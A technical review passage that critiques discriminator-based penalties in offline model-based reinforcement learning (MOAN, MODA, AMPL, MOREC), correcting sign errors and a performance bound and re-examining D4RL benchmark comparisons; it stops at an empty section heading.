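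The two terms are also on different scales. MOPO uses the predicted standard deviation, while MOAN's formula uses its square, the variance. If the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.1, MOPO's term is 0.1 and MOAN's variance term is 0.01, while the discriminator term can be anywhere from 0 to 1.41. Rescaling the state variables would change the variance but not the ideal discriminator's output. A single weight η multiplies both terms, so it cannot correct an imbalance between them.

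### The sign of the discriminator term

D is high for real transitions, and Yang and colleagues define the model's "confidence" as the probability the discriminator assigns to a generated sample being real. They also write that the penalty applies to state-action pairs with "high uncertainty and low probability". But √(2D) increases with D, so the printed formula gives the largest penalty to the transitions that look most real.

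The table compares the printed term with a version that uses 1 − D. The last column gives max(0, 1 − w), where w = D/(1 − D). This is the transition's contribution to the model's total variation error when the discriminator is ideal and the state-action pairs match.

| D | √(2D), as printed | √(2(1 − D)), reversed | Contribution to model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.18 | 0.57 |
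| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0 |

The reversed version matches the description in the text. Under these ideal conditions, it is also never smaller than the error, as MOPO's lower bound requires. But it can be much larger than the error. A perfect model has D = 0.5 everywhere on the data, so each of its predictions receives a penalty of 1, equal to the largest possible total variation distance.

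The robot that leaps from a walk into a run shows how much the sign matters. Before any penalty, the leap has a value of 19 under the model and walking has a value of 10. If the discriminator correctly gives the impossible leap D = 0 and every other transition D = 0.5, then, ignoring the variance term, each ordinary step is penalized by η. At a discount of 0.9, the penalties over a lifetime of such steps total 10η.

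With the printed formula, the leap receives no penalty. Leaping is worth 19 − 9η and walking is worth 10 − 10η, so the penalty widens the gap from 9 to 9 + η. Detecting the error perfectly therefore makes the policy more likely to exploit it. With the reversed formula, the leap receives a penalty of 1.41η, and the gap shrinks to 9 − 0.41η. The policy stops leaping only when η exceeds about 22, whereas a penalty of 1 at the leap and 0 elsewhere would need a weight of only 9. The reversed formula needs a larger weight because most of its penalty falls equally on every step and doesn't discourage the leap.

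A misprint is quite possible. The training algorithm in the same paper adds the gradient of the model's loss to its weights, which would increase a loss that training is meant to reduce. The paper also describes the penalty as constraining the policy "to the out-of-distribution region", where it must mean away from it. The printed formula may come from substituting D for the divergence in the √(2·JS) term of MOAN's theorem. That would reverse the penalty's effect, because a large D is a good sign, unlike a large divergence.

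The instructions in Yang and colleagues' code repository do not show which sign the source code uses, and it remains unconfirmed. The code would agree with the text if it used 1 − D, or if it swapped the labels so that a high output means generated data. The instructions give three example commands, each with a rollout length of 5 and an option called "d-coeff" set to 0.1. The name suggests a weight for the discriminator, which could be α or η.

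If it is η, the discriminator term can lower a reward by at most 0.14. An expert hopper policy earns about 3.2 per step (a return of 3,234 over a 1,000-step episode). A term that small might do little harm even with the wrong sign, so MOAN's good scores are not evidence that the experiments used the right sign. A plot of MOAN's penalty against the model's true error does not settle the sign either, because the plotted penalty also includes the variance.

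### Returns on D4RL

Yang and colleagues trained MOAN five times on each of the twelve datasets and report that it performed best on seven, counting any score within 5% of the highest as best. MOAN has the highest score on only four: hopper medium, walker2d medium, hopper medium-replay and halfcheetah medium-expert. On the last of these, it ties with RAMBO at 95.4.

MOAN does worst relative to other methods on the random datasets for hopper and walker2d and on walker2d medium-expert. On the random datasets, it scores 31.2 for hopper and 18.2 for walker2d, while MOReL scores 53.6 and 37.3. On walker2d medium-expert, it scores 83.4, with a standard deviation of 12.7 across runs, while three model-free methods, which train on the recorded transitions without a dynamics model, score about 110. MOAN's average of 73.1 is still the highest among the methods in the table with a score on every dataset,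 ahead of RAMBO at 67.7.

MOAN's advantage over MOPO appears much larger. MOPO averages 36.7 in the same table, so MOAN appears to double its performance. MOPO is also the natural baseline for judging the discriminator, because the two algorithms share their model structure and much of their penalty.

However, Yang and colleagues took the baseline scores in this table from the original papers, so MOPO's scores date from 2020. *Reward-Consistent Dynamics Models are Strongly Generalizable for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists an average of 70.3 for MOPO on the same twelve tasks.

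| Dataset | MOAN | MOPO, in Yang and colleagues | MOPO, in Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah random | 39.2 | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| hopper random | 31.2 | 11.7 | 31.7 |
| walker2d random | 18.2 | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| halfcheetah medium | 63.5 | 42.3 | 73.0 |
| hopper medium | 101.3 | 28.0 | 62.8 |
| walker2d medium | 89.7 | 17.8 | 84.1 |
| halfcheetah medium-replay | 65.3 | 53.1 | 72.1 |
| hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 67.5 | 103.5 |
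| walker2d medium-replay | 78.1 | 39.0 | 85.6 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 95.4 | 63.3 | 90.8 |
| hopper medium-expert | 108.3 | 23.7 | 81.6 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 83.4 | 44.6 | 112.9 |
| Average | 73.1 | 36.7 | 70.3 |

Against the newer scores, MOAN's lead over MOPO shrinks from 36 points to just under 3. MOAN is ahead on seven datasets and behind on five. The lead comes entirely from Hopper medium, and MOPO's average is slightly higher on the other eleven datasets.

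Part of the change probably comes from the data, because D4RL datasets with the same name differ between versions. The 2020 MOPO scores are for the first version, while Luo and colleagues used version 2. The example commands in Yang and colleagues' repository also name a version 2 dataset. If they used version 2 throughout, their table compares MOAN's scores on version 2 with MOPO's scores on the first version.

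Tuning is the other likely cause. Luo and colleagues built their software on OfflineRL-Kit, a code library with its own version of MOPO and its own default settings. When they combined MOPO with their method, MOREC, which uses a discriminator to filter transitions, they tuned the penalty weight separately for each dataset. The chosen weights ran from 0.25 on walker2d medium-replay to 15 on hopper medium, while the 2020 MOPO settings ran only from 0.5 to 5. Nobody has separated the effect of newer data from that of better tuning, but neither effect comes from a discriminator.

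Copying scores also introduces errors. Yang and colleagues list COMBO, another model-based method, at 54.2 on walker2d medium, which is also its halfcheetah medium score. Luo and colleagues list it at 81.9, which the MOAN table gives as MOReL's score on walker2d medium. The two papers agree on the other eleven COMBO scores, so this is probably a transcription error. It does not change which method ranks first on that dataset.

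The newer table also contains stronger competitors. EDAC, a model-free method that penalises uncertainty in the critic's estimates, averages 76.0. MOBILE, which penalises disagreement about long-run value among an ensemble of dynamics models, averages 80.0. Neither appears in MOAN's comparison, though EDAC dates from 2021.

None of this shows that MOPO is as good as MOAN. The scores still come from different codebases and tuning budgets, so a gap of 3 points is too small to interpret. But the doubling in the original table is almost no evidence of what the discriminator contributes.

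### What the ablations leave open

An ablation, which removes or varies one component and keeps the rest fixed, could answer that question better than a comparison between papers. Yang and colleagues ran two ablations. In the first, they trained MOAN on hopper with α at 0, 0.1 and 1. They found that a large α made training unstable because the discriminator's noisy signal dominated the model's updates, while a small α gave unremarkable performance.

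Setting α to 0 tests whether adversarial training improves the dynamics model, because it removes the discriminator from the model's loss. It does not test the penalty, because the discriminator stays in the reward formula. The discriminator's two uses also conflict. As the model's predictions become harder to tell from real data, D gets closer to 0.5 across the data, and the penalty distinguishes less well between predictions.

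The second ablation varied η. Yang and colleagues found that too large a value made the policy over-cautious, as one would expect of any penalty. Because η multiplies both the variance and the discriminator term, setting it to 0 would remove both, and a drop in performance could come entirely from losing the variance.

They also plotted learning curves for MOAN, MOPO and the model-free method CQL, and MOAN's were higher throughout training. The comparison with MOPO is closer to a direct test of the penalty, but the two methods also train their models differently.

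The missing experiment would use one trained model and one discriminator to train policies with the variance alone, the discriminator term alone, and both, tuning η separately for each. A fourth version with a constant in place of D would also be useful, since √(2D) stays near 1 when D stays near 0.5. A constant penalty doesn't change the ranking of policies on halfcheetah, where episodes never end early. On hopper and walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so a constant penalty makes each further step upright slightly less valuable.

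### A GAN that generates whole transitions

*Urban-Focused Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Data Sharing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a discriminator differently. Its algorithm, MODA, uses GPS records from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen in the summer of 2016 to learn strategies for drivers looking for passengers. A state describes traffic, demand and other features of the 5 × 5 block of map cells around the taxi. The driver can move to one of eight neighbouring cells, stay put or end the trip.

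Each driver is a separate task, and few drivers have enough data to train on alone. MODA therefore adds stretches of driving from other drivers whose behaviour looks similar. It then fits a dynamics model to the enlarged dataset by maximum likelihood and trains a generative adversarial network on the same data.

MODA's generator is separate from the dynamics model. It takes random noise and produces an entire transition, including the state and action, whereas MOAN's model receives a state and action and predicts only the outcome. MODA's discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's transitions from recorded ones. After training, it scores the dynamics model's predictions, which were never among its negative training examples.

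The ideal output is therefore p/(p + g), where p is the density of the recorded transitions and g is the density of those produced by the noise-driven generator. The formula does not include the dynamics model's distribution, so a systematic error in that model lowers D only if it produces transitions that the generator also produces more often than they occur in the data. Zhao and colleagues argue that the discriminator performs better outside the dataset because the generator can go beyond it. That could happen if the generator covered the region around the data, but it is trained to imitate the data, and if it did so perfectly, D would be 0.5 on every recorded transition.

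MODA uses D as a cutoff rather than a graded penalty. The discriminator classifies each transition the dynamics model produces, and a rejected transition ends the episode with a very low reward. This is MOReL's HALT state with a discriminator in place of the ensemble-disagreement test. MODA then trains the policy with soft actor-critic.

As with MOAN, the printed formula has the comparison backwards. It ends the episode when D is at or above the threshold, but according to the sentence below it, a higher score means a more reliable transition. Here the appendix resolves the contradiction by explaining that the discriminator outputs 0 or 1, and that a 0 means a false transition and ends the episode. Zhao and colleagues do not give a value for the threshold.

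With a hard cutoff, a single false alarm ends the rollout. If the discriminator wrongly rejects 5% of good transitions, independently at each step, only 36% of accurate 20-step rollouts reach the end. Zhao and colleagues start their rollouts from recorded states partly for this reason. They expect that the discriminator would usually reject a randomly generated state as unrealistic and end the episode immediately, even if the dynamics model could predict what follows accurately.

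MODA has the kind of ablation that MOAN lacks. Removing the adversarial network lowered the average return over three drivers from 134.1 to 99.3, with a drop of at least 30 points for each driver. These drops are large compared with the variation between runs, though there were only three runs per driver. The best model-free baselines averaged about 120, and MOReL averaged 105.6.

This is good evidence that stopping rollouts helped in this setting, but weaker evidence for using a discriminator to decide when to stop, because removing the network left the policy with no protection against model errors. MOReL is the more relevant comparison, but it may have had less data. The appendix describes MOReL's models as trained on a single driver's records, while the main text says every method used the enlarged datasets.

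The test environment was also a learned model. Zhao and colleagues built it as an ensemble of five networks with the same structure as MODA's dynamics model, fitted to the full dataset. The extra data should make it more accurate than the models used to train the policies, but it can still be wrong in the same places. A policy that exploited an error they share would score well in this test but might do poorly at finding real passengers in Shenzhen.

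## The performance guarantee and where its proof stops short

Yang and colleagues support MOAN's penalty with a theorem that gives a lower bound on a policy's real return. The theorem as printed is false, because it fails even for a perfect dynamics model. Correcting a sign and restoring a missing scale factor makes the bound valid. However, the corrected bound is never tighter than MOPO's bound with an exact error estimate, and MOAN's penalty does not follow from it. The corrected bound leads to a different discriminator term, and an earlier algorithm, AMPL, uses a similar one.

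### The theorem and its proof

The intended bound has three parts. A policy's real return is at least its return in the model, minus the model's average error on the dataset, minus a term for the gap between the state-action pairs in the dataset and those the policy visits in the model. The formula that Yang and colleagues print has a plus before the last term:

J̄_real(π) ≥ J̄_model(π) − γ·E_data[d(s, a)] + √(2·JS(ρ_data, ρ_roll)).

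J̄ = (1 − γ)J is the discounted average reward per step. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks forever and earns a return of J = 10 has J̄ = 1. As before, d is the total variation (TV) distance between the true and predicted next states, and ρ_data and ρ_roll are the occupancies of the dataset and the rollouts. E_data and E_roll are averages over those two distributions.

The proof begins with the same identity as MOPO's, rescaled to averages:

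J̄_real(π) − J̄_model(π) = −γ·E_roll[G(s, a)],

where G is the amount by which the model's predicted next state overstates the real long-run value. This average runs over the policy's rollouts, where nobody knows the true dynamics. Yang and colleagues therefore add and subtract the average over the dataset:

E_roll[G] = E_data[G] + (E_roll[G] − E_data[G]).

The first part depends on the model's error at recorded state-action pairs and is bounded by d. The bracket contains the averages of one function under the two occupancies, so the TV distance between them bounds it. The last step replaces that distance with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which a discriminator can estimate.

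This last step is correct. Let m be the 50:50 mixture of two distributions p and q. The TV distance from p to m is half the distance from p to q, and so is the distance from q to m. Pinsker's inequality limits the square of a TV distance to half the corresponding Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Applying it to both halves gives

TV(p, q)² = 2·[TV(p, m)² + TV(q, m)²] ≤ KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = 2·JS(p, q).

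A few cases confirm it numerically:

| Two distributions | TV | JS | √(2·JS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussians with means 0 and 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.197 | 0.030 | 0.246 |
| Coins that land heads 50% and 90% of the time | 0.400 | 0.102 | 0.451 |
| No overlap | 1 | 0.693 | 1.177 |

The inequality assumes a TV distance that ranges from 0 to 1. The proof also defines distances using functions whose absolute value is at most δ. With δ = 1, the resulting distance ranges from 0 to 2, so the right-hand side of the inequality would have to double.

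### Correcting the sign and the scale

The theorem adds the occupancy term, but the proof subtracts it. The plus sign must be wrong, because the formula fails for a perfect model. Such a model has zero error, so every policy has the same return in it as in the real environment. For any policy whose occupancy differs from the dataset's, the printed formula would then make the real return strictly greater than itself.

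The proof also assumes that long-run values are at most δ in size, but omits this factor when it introduces the TV distance. The missing factor is the constant in MOPO's bound, V_max = r_max/(1 − γ) for rewards between 0 and r_max, which is 20 for the robot that leaps from a walk into a run. The model is right everywhere in the robot's dataset, so E_data[d] is 0. Leaping has an average reward of 1.9 in the model. The JS term cannot exceed 1.18, so even with the sign corrected, the theorem would guarantee a real average of at least 0.72, but the real average is 0.1.

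Rescaling the rewards so that no value exceeds 1 would legitimately remove the factor, but at a discount of 0.99 this limits rewards to at most 0.01 per step. On the original scale, the penalty weight η absorbs the factor, and the user has to tune η without guidance from the theorem.

Related results on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) keep the factor. GAIL trains a policy to visit the same state-action pairs as an expert by rewarding it for pairs that a discriminator classifies as the expert's. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds the difference in return between expert and imitator by √(2·JS)·r_max/(1 − γ), for rewards between 0 and r_max. The corresponding bound in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) is twice as large, as expected if rewards can also be negative.

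The data occupancy changes meaning midway through MOAN's proof. Yang and colleagues introduce it as the behaviour policy's occupancy in the real environment, which the dataset samples. Two of the displayed steps instead use that policy's occupancy in the model, and the final step and the theorem use the real-environment occupancy again. This inconsistency is easy to fix, because adding and subtracting an average works for any distribution that stays the same throughout.

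A small reordering also gives a better constant. G is at most V_max·d, and d lies between 0 and 1, so

E_roll[G] ≤ V_max·E_roll[d] ≤ V_max·(E_data[d] + TV(ρ_data, ρ_roll)).

Applying the TV bound to G directly, as the printed proof does, would double the occupancy term, because G can lie anywhere between −V_max and V_max. The corrected theorem is therefore

J̄_real(π) ≥ J̄_model(π) − γ·V_max·(E_data[d] + √(2·JS(ρ_data, ρ_roll))).

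It still assumes that the model's rewards are correct. MOAN's model predicts rewards too, and errors in those predictions would need a further term.

### Is it tighter than MOPO's bound?

Yang and colleagues say that their bound is tighter than MOPO's because MOPO did not consider the distribution discrepancy. But Yu and colleagues measure the model's error along the policy's own rollouts, so their bound already accounts for any shift away from the data. With the exact error as the penalty, their floor is

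J̄_model(π) − γ·V_max·E_roll[d].

The derivation of the corrected MOAN bound reaches this expression and then replaces E_roll[d] with something at least as large, so MOAN's floor can never be higher than the one this expression gives. The printed plus sign would raise the floor but make the bound false. In practice, MOPO's floor could still be lower than MOAN's, since a crude estimate u could far exceed the true error.

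The robot shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that half of the dataset's state-action pairs are walking and half are running.

| Policy | Average reward in the model | Real average reward | MOPO's floor, exact error | Corrected MOAN floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep walking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −10.8 |
| Leap, then run | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −10.5 |

Rewards in this example are never negative, so a floor of −10 adds no information. The floors also rank the two policies in the wrong order. The leaping policy spends only a tenth of its discounted time in the model on the leap, and the rest on ordinary running, which the dataset contains. If 60% of the dataset were walking, the floors would be −9.3 for walking and −11.9 for leaping, and walking would rank higher. Here the choice between the policies depends on the mix of behaviour in the dataset, even though the model's error is the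 same in both cases.

More generally, for any discount above 0.5, the corrected bound cannot guarantee any policy a return above the behaviour policy's real return, even if the model is perfect. The behaviour policy's real average reward, E_data[r], and the learned policy's average reward in the model, E_roll[r], can differ by at most r_max·TV(ρ_data, ρ_roll). The bound subtracts at least γ·r_max/(1 − γ) times the same distance. At a discount of 0.99, moving away from the data can therefore raise the average reward by at most r_max·TV, but incurs a penalty of at least 99 times that amount.

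With a perfect model and the same starting states as in the data, the behaviour policy has the highest lower bound on return, so maximising the bound would mean imitating the data. MOPO's bound does not have this limitation, because with a perfect model and u = 0 every policy's lower bound equals its real return. A smaller weight on the occupancy term leaves room to improve on the behaviour policy in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees the result.

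### From a divergence to a penalty on each transition

MOAN's formula replaces the theorem's JS with D, the score of a single transition. If the model is perfect and the policy is identical to the behaviour policy, JS is 0 and the bound subtracts nothing. But D is 0.5 everywhere, so the discriminator's penalty is a constant 1, whether the formula uses D or 1 − D. Computing JS requires averaging logarithms over both distributions and then taking a square root, so it cannot be computed from D at one point.

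Timing is another obstacle. The JS term changes with the policy, because ρ_roll is the policy's occupancy in the model. MOAN's frozen discriminator has never seen that policy's rollouts. Its loss, at recorded state-action pairs, estimates the average JS divergence between true and predicted next states. This quantity does appear in the bound, but in the other term:

E_data[d] ≤ √(2·E_data[JS(T, T̂)]).

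MOAN's discriminator measures model error on the data, whereas the theorem uses a discriminator to measure the occupancy gap. Model error on the data is the same for every policy, so it cannot help choose between them. The variance Σ in MOAN's penalty does not come from this theorem either. The argument for penalizing a policy for model error on its own rollouts comes from MOPO.

The link between a discriminator and JS also requires an ideal discriminator, which *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* explicitly assumes. A weaker discriminator underestimates JS, so the lower bound subtracts too little and may exceed the real return.

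Xu, Li and Yu address this problem for GAIL in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020). When the discriminator comes from a limited class of networks, they replace JS with a "neural network distance", the largest difference in average output that any network in the class can produce between the two distributions. Two distributions can be far apart in JS but close in this distance if no network in the class can separate them.

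A very flexible discriminator causes the opposite problem. Two finite samples from the same continuous distribution almost surely share no points, so a network that can memorise them separates them perfectly. The estimated divergence is then ln 2, although the true value is 0. Xu and colleagues find that a simpler discriminator class reduces the error from finite samples, but a richer one is needed to keep the difference in return small. Yang and colleagues say that MOAN's discriminator is easy to train partly because it is simple, but nobody has checked whether it is rich enough for the JS term to be informative.

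Xu and colleagues also give a reason to train dynamics models adversarially. If training minimises one-step prediction error, the error in a policy's value can grow with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). With GAIL-style adversarial training, it grows only in proportion to the horizon. At a discount of 0.99, these factors are 10,000 and 100. The result does not carry over to MOAN's first stage, which compares single predictions made at recorded state-action pairs. GAIL compares the states and actions that the learner reaches, so its divergence already includes errors that build up over several steps.

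### A discriminator term that follows from the bound

The corrected bound does lead to a per-transition term. Only the model return and the JS term depend on the policy. The JS term is

JS = ln 2 + ½·max_D {E_data[ln D] + E_roll[ln(1 − D)]}.

At the ideal D, small changes to the discriminator have no first-order effect on this expression. A small change to the policy therefore affects JS only through the rollouts, by half the change in E_roll[ln(1 − D)]. Including the square root and the scale factor, a small step that improves the bound is one that increases the average of

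r̃ = r − κ·ln(1 − D), with κ = γ·V_max/(2·√(2·JS)).

Since ln(1 − D) is negative, this is a bonus. It grows as the rollouts look more like the data, while MOAN's printed penalty moves in the opposite direction. The bonus is 0.11κ at D = 0.1, 0.69κ at D = 0.5 and 2.30κ at D = 0.9.

This is GAIL's reward for the policy, with the dataset as the expert and the learned model in place of the real environment. (Xu and colleagues swap the labels, so D is high for the policy's samples.) Shen, Zhao and colleagues had already proposed the same combination in *Model-based Policy Optimization with Unsupervised Model Adaptation* (2020). Their lower bound, for a method that keeps collecting data online, contains the same gap between data and rollout occupancies, and they point out that running GAIL on the dynamics model could reduce it. They keep the reward factor and a further term for how differently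 the current and earlier policies behave in the real environment.

Shen and colleagues chose not to train the policy this way because doing so could slow learning and is unnecessary when the model is accurate. Instead, they adjust the model so that its internal features are similar for real and simulated inputs. They also drop the term for policy differences because it would discourage exploration. An offline learner cannot collect new data by exploring, so neither decision necessarily applies to it.

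The derivation holds only for the current policy, so the discriminator needs retraining as the policy changes. If D stays fixed, the bonus becomes an ordinary reward function, and the policy can collect it by repeating whichever transitions have the highest D. Retraining lowers D on those transitions as they become more common in the rollouts than in the data. The rollouts should also represent the policy's full occupancy. One-step or five-step rollouts do not, because they keep restarting from recorded states.

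The weight κ grows without limit as JS approaches zero, so a practical algorithm would probably use a fixed weight. The bonus is never negative, which favours longer episodes on hopper and walker2d. Subtracting κ·ln 2 would make the bonus zero at D = 0.5.

This discriminator takes only states and actions. One that takes whole transitions can replace both subtracted terms, because E_roll[d] is at most twice the TV distance between recorded and generated transitions. The bound follows from applying the triangle inequality from generated transitions to recorded ones, and then to the true dynamics at the rollouts' state-action pairs. With whole transitions as input, a wrong next state lowers D even when the action is familiar.

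Even this version may not stop the robot from leaping. While the policy only walks, running appears in the data but not in the rollouts, so the ideal D for running is 1 and the bonus there is unlimited. In the model, the policy can reach running by leaping. Once it does, retraining drives D for the leap to 0, but this removes the bonus only for that single step, not for the running that follows.

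### AMPL: alternating between the model and the policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*, use a discriminator that does keep up with the policy. Their algorithm, AMPL, starts from another lower bound and alternates between improving the policy and refitting the model to raise it. The theorem limits the difference between real and model returns:

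|J̄_real(π) − J̄_model(π)| ≤ [γ·r_max/(√2·(1 − γ))]·√K,

K = E_data[ω(s, a)·KL(T·π_b ‖ T̂·π)].

The KL divergence compares the distribution of the next state and action under the real environment and the behaviour policy π_b with their distribution under the model and the current policy π. The weight ω is the ratio of the current policy's occupancy in the real environment to the dataset's. It turns the average over the data into an average over the state-action pairs that the current policy would visit in the real environment. MOPO instead averages over the policy's rollouts in the model.

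The KL divergence splits into the model's error plus the average divergence between the two policies. The policy divergence has nothing to do with model error and only loosens the bound, but it encourages the policy to stay close to the data during training. The printed constant is right for rewards between 0 and r_max, but the paper allows rewards as low as −r_max, for which the constant should be twice as large. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tune the weight anyway.

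Because the theorem uses the weight ω, it needs the dataset to cover everything the policy would do in the real environment. If the policy leaps and the dataset contains no leap, no finite weight can make the recorded pairs represent it. MOPO's bound and the corrected MOAN bound don't need this coverage.

For model training, AMPL estimates ω and refits the model by maximum likelihood, giving more weight to the transitions that the current policy would visit more often. Policy training needs a different approach because the policy is implicit. It turns random noise into actions through a network and has no density to use in a KL formula. KL can be estimated from samples alone, but that estimate involves an exponential and is unstable, so AMPL switches to JS and a discriminator.

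The guarantee does not extend past the step that replaces KL with JS. The appendix to *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning* first assumes that ω has a finite maximum, then makes this replacement using an "approximately equal" sign. A small JS does not imply a small KL, because JS never exceeds 0.693 while KL can be infinite. AMPL also drops ω from the policy's objective and removes the square root for numerical stability.

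The remaining term is close to the repaired one. The discriminator trains on recorded state-action pairs as real examples. To generate the negative examples, the policy picks an action at a sampled state, the model predicts the next state, and the policy picks another action there. Both pairs are used as negatives. Each iteration updates the discriminator, and then the policy minimises the average of ln(1 − D) together with the negative of its estimated long-run reward. This correctly favours high D. The term is in the policy's loss, not the reward, so the critic does not add up its future values.

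AMPL's discriminator scores the two state-action pairs separately, so it cannot detect whether the second state follows from the first. In the robot example, it could flag the leap as an unfamiliar action, but the running afterward would look normal. It would also miss a wrong but plausible outcome of a familiar action.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested variants of AMPL on 16 D4RL datasets (nine for locomotion, three for mazes and four for a robotic hand), with five training runs each.

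| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| AMPL, with the unweighted JS term | 83.8 |
| Model trained once, without ω | 69.1 |
| JS term weighted by ω | 46.6 |
| No discriminator term | 16.6 |
| KL term weighted by ω, as in the theorem | 10.2 |
| Unweighted KL term | 9.7 |

The version closest to the theorem did worse than the version with no such term. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest unstable estimation as the cause, which would make the result evidence about the estimator more than about the bound. Either way, AMPL's performance cannot be attributed to its guarantee.

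The fall from 83.8 to 16.6 is strong evidence that a retrained discriminator with the right sign can keep a policy from failing. As with MODA, though, removing the discriminator term left little else to restrain the policy, and the experiment does not compare the term with an ensemble penalty in the same algorithm. On halfcheetah medium-replay, the term lowered the score from 67.3 to 44.6. Staying close to the data hurts performance when the model is good enough to support a better policy.

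AMPL's lead over MOPO, like MOAN's, depends on which MOPO scores are used. On the nine locomotion datasets, AMPL averages 76.1, the MOPO runs in the same paper average 43.8, and the newer MOPO scores from Luo and colleagues average 85.2.

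## Filtering, reweighting and reward correction with the same classifier

A classifier that separates real transitions from generated ones can help offline training without subtracting its raw output from the reward. MOREC uses it to choose among several predicted next states, which only requires better predictions to score higher. Weighting rollouts or training examples by the classifier's output also requires the size of the density ratio to be right. DARC and DARA do change the reward, but they use the difference between two classifiers' log-odds, which removes the occupancy factor and leaves only the dynamics.

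### How MOREC chooses a next state

MOREC treats the real environment's dynamics as an expert to imitate, whose "state" is a state-action pair and whose "action" is the next state. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, to learn a "dynamics reward" that should be high for real transitions. Luo and colleagues follow GAIL, so this reward comes from a discriminator with the same cross-entropy objective as MOAN's.

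The negatives come from an adversarial dynamics model used only to generate them. It predicts next states at recorded state-action pairs, and PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, trains it to fool the discriminator. Luo and colleagues don't use this model for policy training because it is too inaccurate. Its root-mean-square error averages 1.34 on the four walker2d datasets, compared with 0.53 for models trained by maximum likelihood. MOREC's rollouts come from an ordinary maximum likelihood ensemble, which never trains against the discriminator.

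Training lasts 5,000 iterations. On the benchmark tasks, MOREC archives a copy of the discriminator every ten iterations and stores at most 40, so that the final score doesn't depend on the last one alone. With D̄ as the average output of the stored copies, the dynamics reward is

r_dyn(s, a, s') = −ln(1 − D̄(s, a, s')).

This is the same function as the bonus derived from MOAN's corrected bound, and it grows as D̄ rises. The pseudocode in the appendix instead averages ln(1 − D) inside the outer logarithm. That version falls as D rises and is never positive. The dynamics rewards plotted in the paper are positive, so the experiments evidently used the formula above.

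A rollout step in MOREC works as follows:

1. The policy picks an action, and each of five ensemble members draws two next states, giving ten candidates.
2. MOREC selects one candidate with probability proportional to exp(r_dyn/κ). The temperature κ is 0.1 or 0, and 0 means taking the highest-scoring candidate.
3. If the selected candidate's dynamics reward is below 0.6, the rollout ends.
4. Otherwise, the rollout continues, and the policy later trains on the transition with the usual ensemble penalty subtracted from its reward.

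Rollouts can last 100 steps, compared with one or five in MOPO. Because the filter keeps the ensemble penalty, it can be added to other algorithms. Luo and colleagues combine it with both MOPO and MOBILE.

All ten candidates share the same state and action, so the occupancy factor is the same for each and cannot affect their order. This is an advantage over a penalty, which has to be comparable across different states and actions. But the stopping rule also needs that comparability, because it applies one fixed threshold to every transition. The threshold, a dynamics reward of 0.6, corresponds to D̄ = 0.45, only slightly below the 0.5 that a perfect model would get from an ideal discriminator. Luo and colleagues chose it by plotting the dynamics reward against the model's true error, which someone with only a dataset could not do. In their plot for walker2d medium-replay, transitions scoring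 below 0.6 had errors above 1.

Ranking also cannot improve on the candidates that the ensemble provides. When the robot leaps from a walk into a run, every ensemble member may predict that it lands running, and all ten candidates are then wrong. Only the stopping rule can help, and whether it triggers depends on D̄ at the leap, which depends on how the discriminators extrapolate. Even a correct stop has a limited effect, because MOREC, unlike MOReL and MODA, does not attach a large negative reward to a rejected transition. Ending the rollout removes the false evidence that leaping leads to a high return but adds no evidence that it fails, so the critic must still estimate the leap's value from other actions.

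The highest-scoring candidate is not necessarily the most realistic one either. In the earlier Gaussian example, real values are centred on 0 and the model's on 0.5. An ideal discriminator's log density ratio falls steadily with x, so choosing the highest score means choosing the lowest of the ten candidates. That candidate averages −1.04, which is further from the real mean than the model's mean. A higher temperature would avoid this. At κ = 1, the selection weight is 1/(1 − D), or 1 + D/(1 − D), and with many candidates the selected states would follow an equal mixture of the model's distribution and the true one.

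MOREC's temperatures are far more selective. At κ = 0.1, a candidate with D̄ = 0.5 is 29 times as likely to be chosen as one with D̄ = 0.3. Such selectivity is reasonable for simulated robots, where the state and action almost completely determine the next state. In a random environment, it could remove outcomes that really occur. If a robot's foot is equally likely to slip left or right off a ridge and the discriminator slightly favours left, then at κ = 0 the policy would rarely practise recovering from a slip to the right.

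### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Luo and colleagues justify averaging the discriminators with a convergence result. Let ℓ(D, P) be the cross-entropy objective when the adversarial model is P, and let f(D) be its minimum over all P, which is how well D does against the model that fools it best. If D and P take alternating gradient steps for T iterations, Proposition 1 states that the average discriminator satisfies

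f(D̄) ≥ max_D f(D) − 3G_D·√(|S|²|A|/T) − 3G_P·√(|S||A|/T).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G_D and G_P are upper limits on the size of the gradients. The shortfall shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

The proof uses the concavity of ℓ in D, which means the average discriminator does at least as well as the individual ones on average. A standard result from online learning then bounds how much either side could have gained by sticking to its best fixed choice. The proposition covers the tabular case, where D has a separate adjustable value for every transition. A second version covers linear functions of fixed features, but neither version applies to the neural networks in the experiments.

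Proposition 1 also does not determine which optimal discriminator training will find. When P matches the recorded dynamics, no discriminator can score above −ln 4. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere scores exactly −ln 4 against every P, so it is optimal, but it would filter nothing because it gives every transition a dynamics reward of 0.69, which is above the stopping threshold. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 on recorded transitions and less on all others is also optimal and far more useful.

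D's values at state-action pairs missing from the dataset do not affect ℓ, so any values there are optimal. The evidence for MOREC's scores outside the data is therefore entirely empirical.

### Returns with and without the filter

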